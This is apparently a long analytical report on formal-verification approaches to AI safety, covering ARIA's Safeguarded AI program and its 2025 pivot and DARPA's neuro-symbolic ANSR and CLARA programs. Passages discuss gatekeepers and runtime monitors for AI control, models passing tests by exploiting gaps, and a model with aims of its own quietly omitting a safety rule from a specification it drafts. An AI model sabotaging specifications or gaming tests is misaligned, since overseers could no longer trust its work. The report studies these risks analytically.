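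Ammann's main reply is that a specification can be much narrower than a list of everything people value. It need only mark the states a system must not enter, which are often easy to name for a particular machine. If the system has a backup controller, it is enough to prove that the backup can always recover. AI systems could also look for situations where two candidate specifications give different results, so that people can decide which one they meant.

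This is a good reply for machines whose dangers engineers already know, but it does not help with dangers nobody has thought of. A backup controller needs its own definition of a safe state, which could omit the same dangers.

Ammann also argues that other approaches to AI safety have to specify the behavior they aim for too, and that an explicit specification at least lets outsiders find mistakes. She contrasts it with training a model on a written list of principles, where it is unclear how the principles affect what the model does. The advantage is real, but only if somebody checks the specification. A precise bound such as 0.0001 may discourage checking, because it makes the result look more certain than the specification justifies.

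### Proofs about a model

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show what verification can and cannot do. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the design of the landing software was free of certain errors, but the tool could not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Only a physical inspection could confirm this.

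He also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this is unfair to the 2024 paper, which requires a failure probability that can be calculated. The grid example supports Martinez Suñe, since its certificate allows failure in one run out of a thousand. But Dickson also quoted an earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro, which makes much stronger claims, including that an AI "can't do what's provably impossible". That is true, but in practice the proof is about a model, and an AI can do things in the real world that are impossible only in the model.

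Hatfield-Dodds thinks the approach only moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather ask directly which harms people fear and why they might or might not happen. Ammann answers that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit and checks them while the system runs.

Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model staying accurate and the monitor checks whether it has. One critic, who was offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, went too far in commenting under Ammann's post that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there were really a guarantee. In the grid example, the monitor would catch the missing sixth station long before a blackout became likely. However, a monitor can only catch errors that show up early. A fault that first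 appeared in a severe storm would already be affecting the grid when the monitor detected it.

The critic has a better case against the word "guaranteed". Another commenter, who works on the approach, thinks the name is misleading because the approach is one layer of protection among several.

### The cost of proofs

Proofs about a system can become much harder as the system grows. If each power station is either on or off, a grid with 10 stations has 1,024 possible states, and one with 50 has more than a quadrillion. A certificate like V makes it unnecessary to check every state, but researchers may not find one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specialists must do a great deal of work to prove even fairly simple facts about ordinary software.

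Neural networks are even harder to verify. Hatfield-Dodds says that a model with a few billion weights, which is small by current standards, is far too large for the verification tools. He adds that researchers cannot simplify the task by treating the weights as exact numbers, because computers round them and rounding causes errors.

The gatekeeper design avoids the worst of this by requiring proofs only about the plan or smaller controller that the large model proposes, not about the large model itself. ARIA also planned to train controllers to be easy to verify, and the backup arrangement shortens the period that each proof has to cover.

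Advocates expected AI to do most of the remaining work. Ammann cited miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems on which the success rate of AI systems had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Dickson accepts that AI may help with proofs, but objects that the hard part is writing the model and gathering the data, and that an AI able to do this might arrive only after the dangers it was meant to prevent.

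His distinction between proving and modeling has held up well. AI has become better at producing proofs, which has weakened the objection about cost, and after changing its plans in 2025, ARIA built its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* around fleets of AI agents that produce verified work. But better proofs don't correct a world model that leaves something out.

### How much of AI the design could reach

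Ammann recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think it promising for chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify what is safe to say. This excludes the best-known products of the leading AI companies. She answers that many narrow applications could add up to something broad, and that verified software for critical infrastructure would make a hostile AI less dangerous even if the AI itself were unverified.

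The critic who was offered co-authorship sees a contradiction in advocates pointing to closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but to the dangers of very general AI to argue that it is urgent. Ammann's point about infrastructure partly answers this, since a water supply that nobody can hack is safer whoever the attacker is. But this answer means that the program would mainly protect other things from AI and affect the design of the leading models only indirectly.

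ARIA's larger aim was to refute the beliefs that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that verified systems could not compete with ordinary ones, and that nobody would use them even if they could. Its thesis is that rival countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems if those systems would make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. This argument relies on a simplified model of how rivals behave. Accepting so little of the value makes sense only if everyone does, because a company that expects its rivals to cheat would be giving up to them an advantage worth up to 95 percent of it.

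Even if no rivals cheat, Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to remain better than explicit software at the things it does best. He therefore expects people to keep using it for those things and to still need another way to make it safe.

ARIA's answer was to be a demonstration that an AI system with a safety guarantee could beat existing methods on both performance and reliability in at least one narrow field, in a use worth billions of pounds if everyone adopted it. It looked for problems that scientists already understood in principle, that had many interacting parts, and for which existing methods offered a fair comparison. The critic who commented on Ammann's post called the approach "vaporware" and said only a demonstration would be persuasive. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were already funding projects to test it.

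## Changing course while AI advances: Safeguarded AI from 2024 to 2026

The demonstration critics wanted was due by the end of 2027. ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI and divided the work into three technical areas. In the tooling area, mathematicians would design languages for writing world models and specifications, and software teams would turn the languages into a usable platform. In the machine learning area, a single organization would adapt leading AI systems to write world models and proofs on that platform. Teams in the applications area would use the result to run a real system, such as an electricity grid or a drug supply chain.

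The areas depended on each other. Under the schedule ARIA gave applicants in June 2025, the mathematicians would hand over a full definition of their languages in September 2026, and the software teams would finish about a year later. The machine learning organization would supply the platform's AI and also be its main customer, since it would approve the software teams' requirements at the start and maintain their code afterward.

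### How ARIA stopped the machine learning work

In April 2025 ARIA opened the first phase of the machine learning area, in which it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

On June 25 ARIA opened the main competition for a single £18 million award, nearly a third of the program's budget. The winner had to be a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to keep its technology in the service of humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security on their own. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and find at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders.

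ARIA never chose a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview dated November 28, 2025, Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. The area was meant to develop abilities that the leading models lacked, but he now expected those models to acquire many of them anyway. Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that he could do this so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then chief executive, when they called him.

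Dalrymple does not give a date for the decision. The published application deadline was October 1, so unless ARIA had extended it, the decision probably came in late September, two months before the public explanation.

ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. Early in 2026 it also shifted the program's applications area toward cybersecurity and dropped the planned second phase of grants for physical systems such as power grids. It let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple then became the program's technical advisor after almost three years in charge, and Nora Ammann took over the program.

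Handovers like this are normal at ARIA, where directors usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that a fixed term forces directors to cut projects that aren't working. In Safeguarded AI, the cuts came before the handover. Ammann had helped run the program since before it began and was one of the two colleagues in the conversation that ended the competition, so the new direction was not a break with her predecessor.

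In the second thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026, ARIA says it made the change because leading models had improved faster than expected and a timely international consensus on using powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely.

### Whether AI really moved faster than expected

Dalrymple's main evidence was a chart by the non-profit METR, which times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released by OpenAI that August. The length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, a pace that would have raised it from 60 to only about 107 minutes by August. ARIA saw somewhat different figures when it made its decision, but these revised ones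 support Dalrymple's claim that several models in a row had beaten expectations.

METR's estimates for later models have supported it too. They were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

But the trend was no longer new when ARIA offered the £18 million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, dates an acceleration on its index of capabilities to April 2024, two months after ARIA published the first thesis, so ARIA could not fairly have been expected to allow for it then. The June 2025 competition is harder to excuse, because METR had published the first version of its chart in March. ARIA even told applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and to predict how the scores would change over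 two years through both their own work and general progress in AI.

METR's tasks also cover only part of what the machine learning organization was meant to do. It would have worked on models that describe the world and specify what is safe, as well as on models that find proofs. There is good evidence that ordinary models are catching up on proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. But the benchmark supplies the specifications, so a high score does not show that a model can write a good specification for a power grid or an accurate model of one. ARIA offers no comparable figures for those skills. It therefore had good reason not to fund better proof search, but weaker reason to assume that the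 other capabilities would develop without its funding.

### Whether an agreement became less likely

The second reason is a judgment about politics, and ARIA gives little evidence for it. When ARIA ended the grid work, it wrote that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

There is some support for this. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to ARIA. But "falsified" is too strong. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Anthropic gave that model only to selected organizations. Developers will hold back some dangerous abilities, at least for a while. This restraint is much weaker than a treaty, but it shows that open release is not inevitable.

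ARIA's two reasons are also connected, because faster progress leaves less time to negotiate. The demonstrations were supposed to build the consensus by showing governments that verified systems could compete with ordinary ones. When ARIA cancelled them, it gave up one of its few ways to make an agreement more likely. Its best defense is that a demonstration at the end of 2027 would have come too late, which METR's figures make plausible.

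### What the program is for now

In November 2025, ARIA still described the program's aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The program now aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems. It was originally meant to show how powerful AI should be deployed, but it now builds verification tools for whatever AI prevails. ARIA no longer counts on governments to require a gatekeeper, and instead wants software and infrastructure to be hard to attack, whoever or whatever the attacker is.

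The tooling area has grown to match. ARIA wants a database in which many AI agents can store programs, specifications and proofs and work on them in parallel. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, just as an ordinary database rejects entries that break its rules. People could not read everything the agents write, so other teams are designing interfaces that show people the specifications and assumptions the proofs depend on. ARIA hopes the underlying theory will play the role that the relational model of 1970 played for modern databases.

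Dalrymple suggested that AI developers, who want difficult new training tasks, could use this toolkit to train their leading models. ARIA will release it as open source for this purpose. A model can sometimes pass a set of programming tests by exploiting gaps in them, but a proof has to cover every case, so developers could reward a model for proofs with less risk that it learns to cheat. If they did, a public program would have influenced how companies train their main models, which XAI is not known to have done. No developer has publicly committed to using the toolkit this way.

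### Cybersecurity in eight-week sprints

The new applications area began with a £20 million funding call on May 20, 2026. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million each, to build security software and prove its key properties. One red team, funded at £2 to £3 million, would try to break everything they built.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a written specification. A red team, which has watched the work throughout, then attacks the component for a week and reports how any successful attack worked. In the last week, the blue team reviews the report and agrees on a new target with ARIA. This lets ARIA set harder targets as AI improves, instead of guessing in 2026 what AI will be able to prove in late 2027. At the end, teams must publish all their specifications and proofs.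 If a team has not taken steps toward commercialization or deployment within a year, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly.

One of ARIA's sample targets is the control software for a private network that connects an organization's devices over the internet and determines which laptop may reach which server. The specification requires that only authorized devices can learn about a server or reach it, even when the organization adds a device, changes its keys or withdraws its access. For example, if an attacker steals a laptop and tries to use it after the owner has reported it missing, the network will block it, provided the proof is correct and its assumptions are true.

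ARIA reported in October 2026 that it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight awards of £2.5 million would use up the £20 million and leave nothing for the red team, so ARIA may have made smaller awards, counted the red team among the eight or found more money.

The call remains open. ARIA reviews new proposals quarterly, according to its *Funding opportunities* page. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page, which advertises the call to British firms, listed October 31 as a cut-off. In early December ARIA had not yet set dates for the next round.

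### Arguments for and against the new direction

Ammann makes the case for the change in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter in SoTA Letters inviting applications. AI models now find flaws that experts missed for decades, and they help attackers and defenders about equally. But defenders also have to install each fix, often on old systems that they cannot easily switch off. Each fix removes only one flaw, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them. The obstacle has been the labor that proofs require. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. She argues that AI can now do much of that work, and cites DARPA's HACMS program, whose verified flight software withstood expert attackers, as evidence that verified software is worth having.

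Events have made her warning more convincing. On October 22, 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. PHP is the kind of shared component ARIA wants teams to secure, though it is far larger than seL4.

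One argument against the change is that proofs of this kind would prevent only some attacks. ARIA estimates that flaws in code alone account for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Much of the rest involves tricking people or tampering with suppliers, which proofs about software do not stop.

It is also unclear how much of this work needs ARIA. ARIA says its programs should pursue work that is unlikely to happen without it. It cancelled the machine learning area because companies would probably develop the same abilities anyway, and its cybersecurity call points to growing investment in AI for formal proof. By the same reasoning, companies could develop verified software without ARIA. ARIA's better argument is that a company has little reason to pay for an open toolkit or for securing old infrastructure, because the benefits are spread across everyone.

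The most serious objection is that the program now depends on leading models staying steerable, that is, continuing to do roughly what people ask. The proof checker would catch a false proof, but ARIA also wants AI to help write the specifications. If a model drafting the specification for the private network left out the rule about withdrawn access, the proof would be valid and the stolen laptop would still get in. A model could omit the rule by accident, or on purpose if it had aims of its own, in a specification too long for anyone to read closely.

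ARIA lists as an open question whether it should assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Human reviewers, the red team and the rule that teams publish their specifications offer some protection if they don't. ARIA is also one of the backers of the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports. So other people are working on keeping models steerable, but Safeguarded AI has no fallback if they fail. The first design also relied on AI for drafting, but it would have put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world. The new program leaves that barrier to whoever deploys the AI.

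### What the funded teams have produced

The best-documented result comes from SAILS, a first-phase applications team led by the start-up HASH. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI. This is useful groundwork, and the team is now working with industrial partners on AI products, but ARIA names none that a company already uses.

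The mathematicians have produced papers, including one from April 2026 on ARIA's reading list by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project. It concerns Lyapunov functions, which are similar to the danger score in the grid example. If the value of such a function never rises as a system runs, the system stays stable. The paper combines these functions with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which researchers prove something about one part of a system by assuming that the other parts behave, and then prove that they do. This addresses an obstacle for the program, because a certificate for an entire power grid may be too hard to find even when certificates for its parts are not. It is hard to tell from other entries on the list what ARIA's funding has achieved. For example, Alessandro Abate leads a funded project, but his paper on the list dates from 2021, three years before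 the program began.

ARIA mainly asked its theorists for a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs, rather than for papers. In August 2026 it listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed, without saying whether the closed ones had finished or been stopped early. The definition was due in September under the original schedule, but ARIA did not mention it on its program page in October.

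The rest has yet to be delivered. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced plans for a first-phase project to give formal guarantees for AI systems that run business processes, using an existing verification tool called PRISM. The software teams are not due to finish the toolkit until 2027. If the cybersecurity projects started on September 1 as planned, the red team should have completed its first attacks in October, but in early December ARIA was still promising on its funding page to announce the winners "in the coming months". So there is no public evidence yet on whether the components can withstand an attack.

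### When to stop part of a program

Most of the evidence that led ARIA to cancel the machine learning competition was public before the competition opened, but ARIA had no rule for what evidence would justify cancelling. It came closer to having such a rule for the software teams. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page on that £14.2 million call, each project faces a decision after 12 months on whether it continues. For the machine learning award, ARIA could have used the measurements it was already asking applicants to make, and announced that it would make no award if off-the-shelf models passed a stated score before the deadline. Every applicant would then have known the risk.

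Even a written rule does not control what gets funded next. If the software teams are on schedule to finish in 2027, they started in about mid-2025, which means ARIA decided to spend more on tooling before those teams reached their own 12-month decision.

Very few people made the decision, and they made it quickly. Dalrymple describes one conversation and one call to the chief executive. A review committee might have taken months, while applicants kept writing proposals and seeking pledges. The disadvantage is that the people who had designed the area also judged whether it was still needed, and did so before the deadline for full proposals. They knew the first-phase teams, so they had some basis for their judgment, but an outsider cannot tell whether ARIA turned away a team that would have been worth £18 million.

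ARIA lost little money by stopping before the award. The applicants lost months of work, and some may have lined up staff and outside funders. Good teams may hesitate to enter another ARIA competition of this size.

ARIA also gave up the planned organization, a non-profit with strict security and a board answerable for how its AI was used, and nothing in the new plan replaces it. The organization was also supposed to tell the software teams what it needed and maintain their code after they finished. ARIA's second thesis lists maintenance of the toolkit after the program ends as an open question. Before cancelling part of a program, an agency should list what the other parts expect from it.

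## Paying for a different architecture: DARPA's programs joining machine learning with logic

ARIA now pays for tools that check the work of whatever kind of AI becomes dominant. DARPA has also paid for a different kind of AI, in which logical rules are used to help make decisions and not only to check them afterward. Its Explainable AI program funded a little of this work, such as the probabilistic logic models at UT Dallas. DARPA later announced two programs devoted entirely to it, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) in June 2022 and Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) in February 2026.

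### How a neuro-symbolic system decides

Suppose that a drone has to choose a place to land. For each site, a neural network examines the camera image and estimates how likely it is that the ground is flat and that a person is nearby. People have written two rules for using these estimates:

- Clear-site rule: a site is clear if the ground is flat and nobody is nearby.
- Landing rule: the drone may land only if the probability that the site is clear is at least 0.95.

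For one site, the network estimates a probability of 0.9 that the ground is flat and 0.2 that somebody is nearby. If the two are independent, the probability that the site is clear is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72

so the drone may not land. The system can print the steps that led to this answer. The landing rule forbids the landing because the clear-site rule gives 0.72, and that figure comes from the estimates 0.9 and 0.2. Logicians would call this chain a proof. An engineer who reads it can see that looking harder for people would not help, since even an empty site would only reach 0.9. If she thinks the drone is too cautious, she can lower the threshold without retraining the network.

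*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes a real system that works much like this. A small network labels the parts of an image and builds a description of the scene. A rule engine then evaluates possible landing sites and records which facts and rules led to each decision. The researchers tested the system in 72 simulated scenarios and in 100 trials with the drone's actual computing hardware, and found it more robust than lightweight systems that rely on learning alone. They did not try to beat the largest models, which would not fit on a drone.

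They name perception errors as the main limitation, because the rules can only work with the facts they receive. In the invented example, the network might miss a person and estimate a probability of 0.99 that the ground is flat and 0.01 that somebody is nearby. The site would score 0.98 and the drone would land near the person, even though the proof contained no logical error.

### Attaching the logic or building it in

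In a loosely coupled system, a language model sends questions to a separate reasoning program. A bank might ask a model whether a loan breaks a regulation. The model would translate the loan into formal facts, call the reasoning program and report the result. Even if the program's logic is flawless, the model can make mistakes in when it calls the program, how it translates the facts and what it does with the answer.

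In a tightly integrated system, the rules also take part in training. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) names DeepProbLog and SLASH as examples of systems that researchers can train end to end in this way. In the drone example, suppose that the trainers know only that the site was in fact clear. Let f be the estimate for flat ground and q the estimate for a person nearby. Training then tries to reduce

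−log( f × (1 − q) )

which is zero when the system is certain that the site is clear and grows as its confidence falls. At f = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the slope is −1/0.9, or about −1.11, for f, and 1/0.8, or 1.25, for q. Training therefore raises f and lowers q, with a slightly stronger push on q. The correction passes through the clear-site rule and reaches the network's weights, although nobody has labeled the ground or the people in the picture.

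This saves labeling, but it can make the explanation wrong. The network could fit every verdict by setting f to 1 for all sites and letting q rise for slopes as well as for people. It would then reject a steep, empty hillside because of the slope, but the reason given in the proof would be a person who wasn't there. Developers can reduce this risk by labeling some slopes and some people separately, though this adds back some of the labeling work.

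DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) counts a system as fully integrated only if logic is "in the guts" of the learning system, so that the model both trains and produces its answers by reasoning. NEUROSYMLAND does not qualify, since its developers can change the rules without touching the network. But its rules are still applied to every site, and ARIA's gatekeeper would likewise have been able to overrule a model it was not part of. An attached reasoner is therefore weak mainly where the neural network can bypass it or ignore its answer.

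### What Assured Autonomy left unsolved

ANSR's predecessor was Assured Autonomy, a program for vehicles and other machines with learned components. According to DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, the earlier program produced tools that use proof and simulation to explore how a machine might behave, and monitors that detect when a learned component meets unexpected inputs. It also produced recovery strategies for avoiding the worst outcomes and a framework for arguing, with evidence, that engineers have dealt with the major hazards.

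These tools made defects easier to find but not to repair. Engineers could only retrain a faulty network, which might not remove the defect. The recovery strategies kept machines safe, but brittle networks triggered them so often that the machines could not finish their jobs. For example, a search drone that flies home whenever the view looks unfamiliar avoids collisions but cannot complete its search. DARPA had reason to stress these limits because it was making the case for a new program, but they are real for any plan that puts checks around an unreliable model.

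### ANSR: a reconnaissance drone with rules

DARPA hypothesized that neural networks fail in new situations because they cannot use background knowledge and treat each set of data as unrelated to the rest. The call sketches one way to train a hybrid. A computer adjusts a network's weights to fit the data, as in ordinary training, then searches for a small program or set of equations that would produce the same data, built from parts that engineers understand. It combines this symbolic part with the network, measures the fit again and repeats the process until the symbolic part stops changing. DARPA offered this as an illustration and left teams free to propose other designs.

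DARPA's web page for the program, *ANSR*, repeats the call's definition of "trustworthy." A trustworthy system must withstand both realistic changes in its surroundings and deliberate attacks, its developers must have a framework that gathers different kinds of evidence about its safety and risk, and its behavior must be predictable with respect to a specification. The definition doesn't depend on users' feelings about the system, so it avoids a weakness of the Explainable AI studies that measured how much people trusted a machine.

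DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names ten organizations for four roles. Eight develop algorithms, including UCLA, Carnegie Mellon and Monash University in Australia. Four of the eight, SRI International, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley and Collins Aerospace, also work on ways to prove that the algorithms are safe and to estimate the remaining risk. The research company STR builds the test scenarios, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory evaluates the results. In its call, DARPA asked the evaluator to act as a red team.

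The teams share one task. An operator marks an area of a crowded city, and a drone has to explore it without further help, work out who is friendly, hostile or neutral, and send back an accurate picture. The plan allows 18 months for testing parts of the mission separately in simulation, assuming the other parts work perfectly. The teams then have 15 months to join the parts and another 15 to try the whole mission in live exercises at military sites.

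DARPA set a target of a tenfold improvement over existing methods. It expected those methods to recognize objects in images with 60 percent accuracy, given a moderate amount of training data. Accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 60 percent, so for this measure the target only makes sense as a cut in errors, from 40 percent to 4. Under a separate target, performance should fall by less than 5 percent when the evaluator changes the kinds of things in a scene or the way they move.

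There is no public evidence that any team has met these targets, and most of what has appeared is groundwork. STR's *HAMERITT* describes a simulator, developed with Microsoft, that generates large numbers of random drone scenarios with realistic camera feeds. The two companies published a paper on it in 2024. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* gives the institute's share of the funding as $5.4 million and describes its framework, TrinityNS, which combines logic programming with foundation models (large pretrained networks). SRI's design therefore includes large models, although DARPA hired the team to find an alternative to scale.

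Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), citing the Pentagon's June 2025 budget papers, lists $9.6 million for ANSR in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, a total of $46.6 million. It attributes the drop in 2026 to a change in how the budget groups programs and, probably, to ANSR's approaching end. DARPA told applicants to assume a January 2023 start, which would put the end of the live exercises around the beginning of 2027. But it didn't name the teams until September 2023, so the most important tests may come later.

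### CLARA: proof as the definition of assurance

CLARA applies the idea to systems made of many AI components, such as a supply chain planner that combines forecasts from several models. On the program's web page, *CLARA*, DARPA says the industry's dominant "tack-on" approach provides limited assurance. In this approach, developers attach specialized reasoning tools to a large language model or something similar.

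Grosof (2026), the program manager, defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability" in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, his slides for applicants. A system must be able to prove its answers automatically, in a form that a subject expert can follow without knowing logic. Safeguarded AI's first design also required a proof, but a small program could check it and nobody had to understand it.

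His main example of rules at work is a 2015 pilot he helped develop to check compliance with Regulation W, a US banking rule. He estimates that it was about 1,000 times faster than the largely manual process of the time and produced about 100 times fewer false alarms. This is encouraging for offices that apply written rules to written records, but it is little evidence about camera systems, because nobody had to recognize anything in an image before the rules could apply.

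The program has two technical areas. Teams in the larger one develop ways to combine learning and reasoning, and a team in the other builds a software library that makes the first group's tools work together. The government evaluator tests the work from both areas over two phases, the first lasting 15 months and the second nine.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Fully verifiable | Fully verifiable |
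| Error rate | No higher than the state of the art | No higher than the state of the art |
| Reliability of the combined system | Better than the state of the art | Better than the state of the art |
| Kinds of AI combined | At least two, one learning and one reasoning | At least three, two of them learning |
| Computing time | Polynomial when answering | Polynomial when answering and when training |
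| Training data for a new task | No target | Less than the state of the art |

"Polynomial" means that computing time may grow with, say, the square or cube of the amount of knowledge, but must not double with every added fact. Logics that can express a great deal usually exceed this limit. Grosof gives the example of 600 statements, each either true or false. A table of probabilities for every combination needs 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the tables need only 60 × 2¹⁰ entries, or 61,440.

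The saving depends on the groups being independent. One prospective applicant asked what happens when nobody knows the structure in advance, and whether learning it would bring back the original difficulty. DARPA replied that it expects learning the structure to be one of the program's technical challenges, but does not accept that this must make the computation intractable. DARPA's reply is more a hope for the research than an answer. *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the agency similarly sees "preliminary hope" in existing systems but also significant limitations.

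Another applicant cited one of Grosof's examples, a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus, and asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before an attack may include the bus. DARPA replied only that the program aims to produce probabilities along with information about how reliable they are. People still have to choose the probability threshold, even if a proof can show that a system followed it.

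Each team's budget for the two years can be at most $2 million, including any contribution of its own. Teams must pay for computing out of this, which is far too little to train anything near the size of a leading model. They may use language models as components, but DARPA will not give them access to any large model. DARPA expects teams to release their software and algorithms as open source, and strongly prefers that they work on data they can share.

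CLARA also brings back some of the common testing that Explainable AI dropped. In two "hackathons", the teams will use tools from the shared library to solve the evaluator's scenarios, and only the best team can collect a bonus, which DARPA caps at $60,000 across both events. For most of the other measures, each team proposes its own problem and the existing methods to compare against, so the results will be hard to rank.

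DARPA extended the proposal deadline to April 17 and, in an amendment to the call, set June 16 as the target date for awards and June 22 as the start. Its program page lists the call but no winners. The Pentagon is also paying for similar research elsewhere. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports a $7.5 million, five-year grant to a team led by Rutgers University for a mathematical theory of systems that learn from data and reason with rules.

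### The argument over built-in structure

The case for building logic into the model is strongest where a network has to act in conditions it hasn't seen. A rule about school buses still applies on a street that wasn't in the training pictures, provided the network recognizes the bus. When the system makes a mistake, an engineer can sometimes find and correct the faulty rule, whereas retraining may fail to fix the defect and may cause others. Background knowledge should also reduce the need for data. Evidence DARPA cited in 2022 included a study in which symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were in a scene, raising accuracy by 30 to 40 percent over the baseline in several cases.

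The case against joining machine learning with logic comes largely from the history of AI. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a system, gain something in the short term, and then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition. Unlike a general method, hand-written knowledge doesn't improve when computers do. DARPA's own call gives the example of Cyc, a collection of tens of millions of rules about the everyday world that is still inadequate for many real tasks.

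DARPA expected a different outcome this time. In June 2022 it called the industry's trend toward models with hundreds of billions of parameters unsustainable because of the computing power and data they need. ChatGPT came out five months later, and developers have since built much more capable models. In the same passage, DARPA made a narrower argument that has held up better: military systems often have little data and computing power. A drone over a city, for example, cannot carry a data center and may lose its connection to one.

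Forecast International also defends DARPA's bet on combining machine learning with logic, arguing that programs like ANSR would be unnecessary if existing methods had already secured the future of military AI. But the existence of a program shows only that its sponsor sees a gap, not that logic will fill it.

Language models that write machine-checked proofs are a harder test for DARPA's position, because reasoning was what neural networks supposedly lacked. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and a program called Lean checked whether its proofs were valid. Off-the-shelf language models, which like AlphaProof have no logic built into their structure, have also written many of the verified programs in the benchmark that ARIA cites.

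Such results are evidence against tight integration much more than against logic, because Lean is itself a traditional symbolic program. A loosely coupled system also benefits from every improvement in language models with little extra work, while a tightly integrated one may need new training or a new design to keep up. Slow logic solvers have been a further handicap. *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly* (Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the best of them run on ordinary processors, so they cannot use the parallel hardware that makes neural networks fast. The paper proposes a solver that can, which would remove part of the handicap.

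But a checker needs a formal statement. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean before AlphaProof began, but no such statement exists for whether the yellow shape at the end of a street is a school bus. Tightly integrating logic with learning could have an advantage here, if knowing where buses usually drive helps a network recognize one. A larger network might learn the same thing from more pictures, though, and developers have usually found that cheaper than writing the knowledge down.

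### What would count as success

To be competitive, the rival architecture would have to beat a leading neural model with a checker attached, since that is what a company would otherwise buy. Both systems should have the same training data and computing budget, and an outside evaluator should choose the test cases, including conditions that neither developer has seen. The baseline should be the best one available on the day of the test. CLARA's teams propose their own comparisons when they apply, and a model that leads at the start will be a weak baseline two years later.

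The evaluator should also count the wrong decisions that came with a valid proof, because the share of decisions with proofs does not show how many were wrong. Suppose each system faces 1,000 scenes with a school bus. The hybrid approves 10 attacks in which its network missed the bus, while the leading model and its checker approve five. The hybrid has followed its rule in all 1,000 scenes but is still the more dangerous system.

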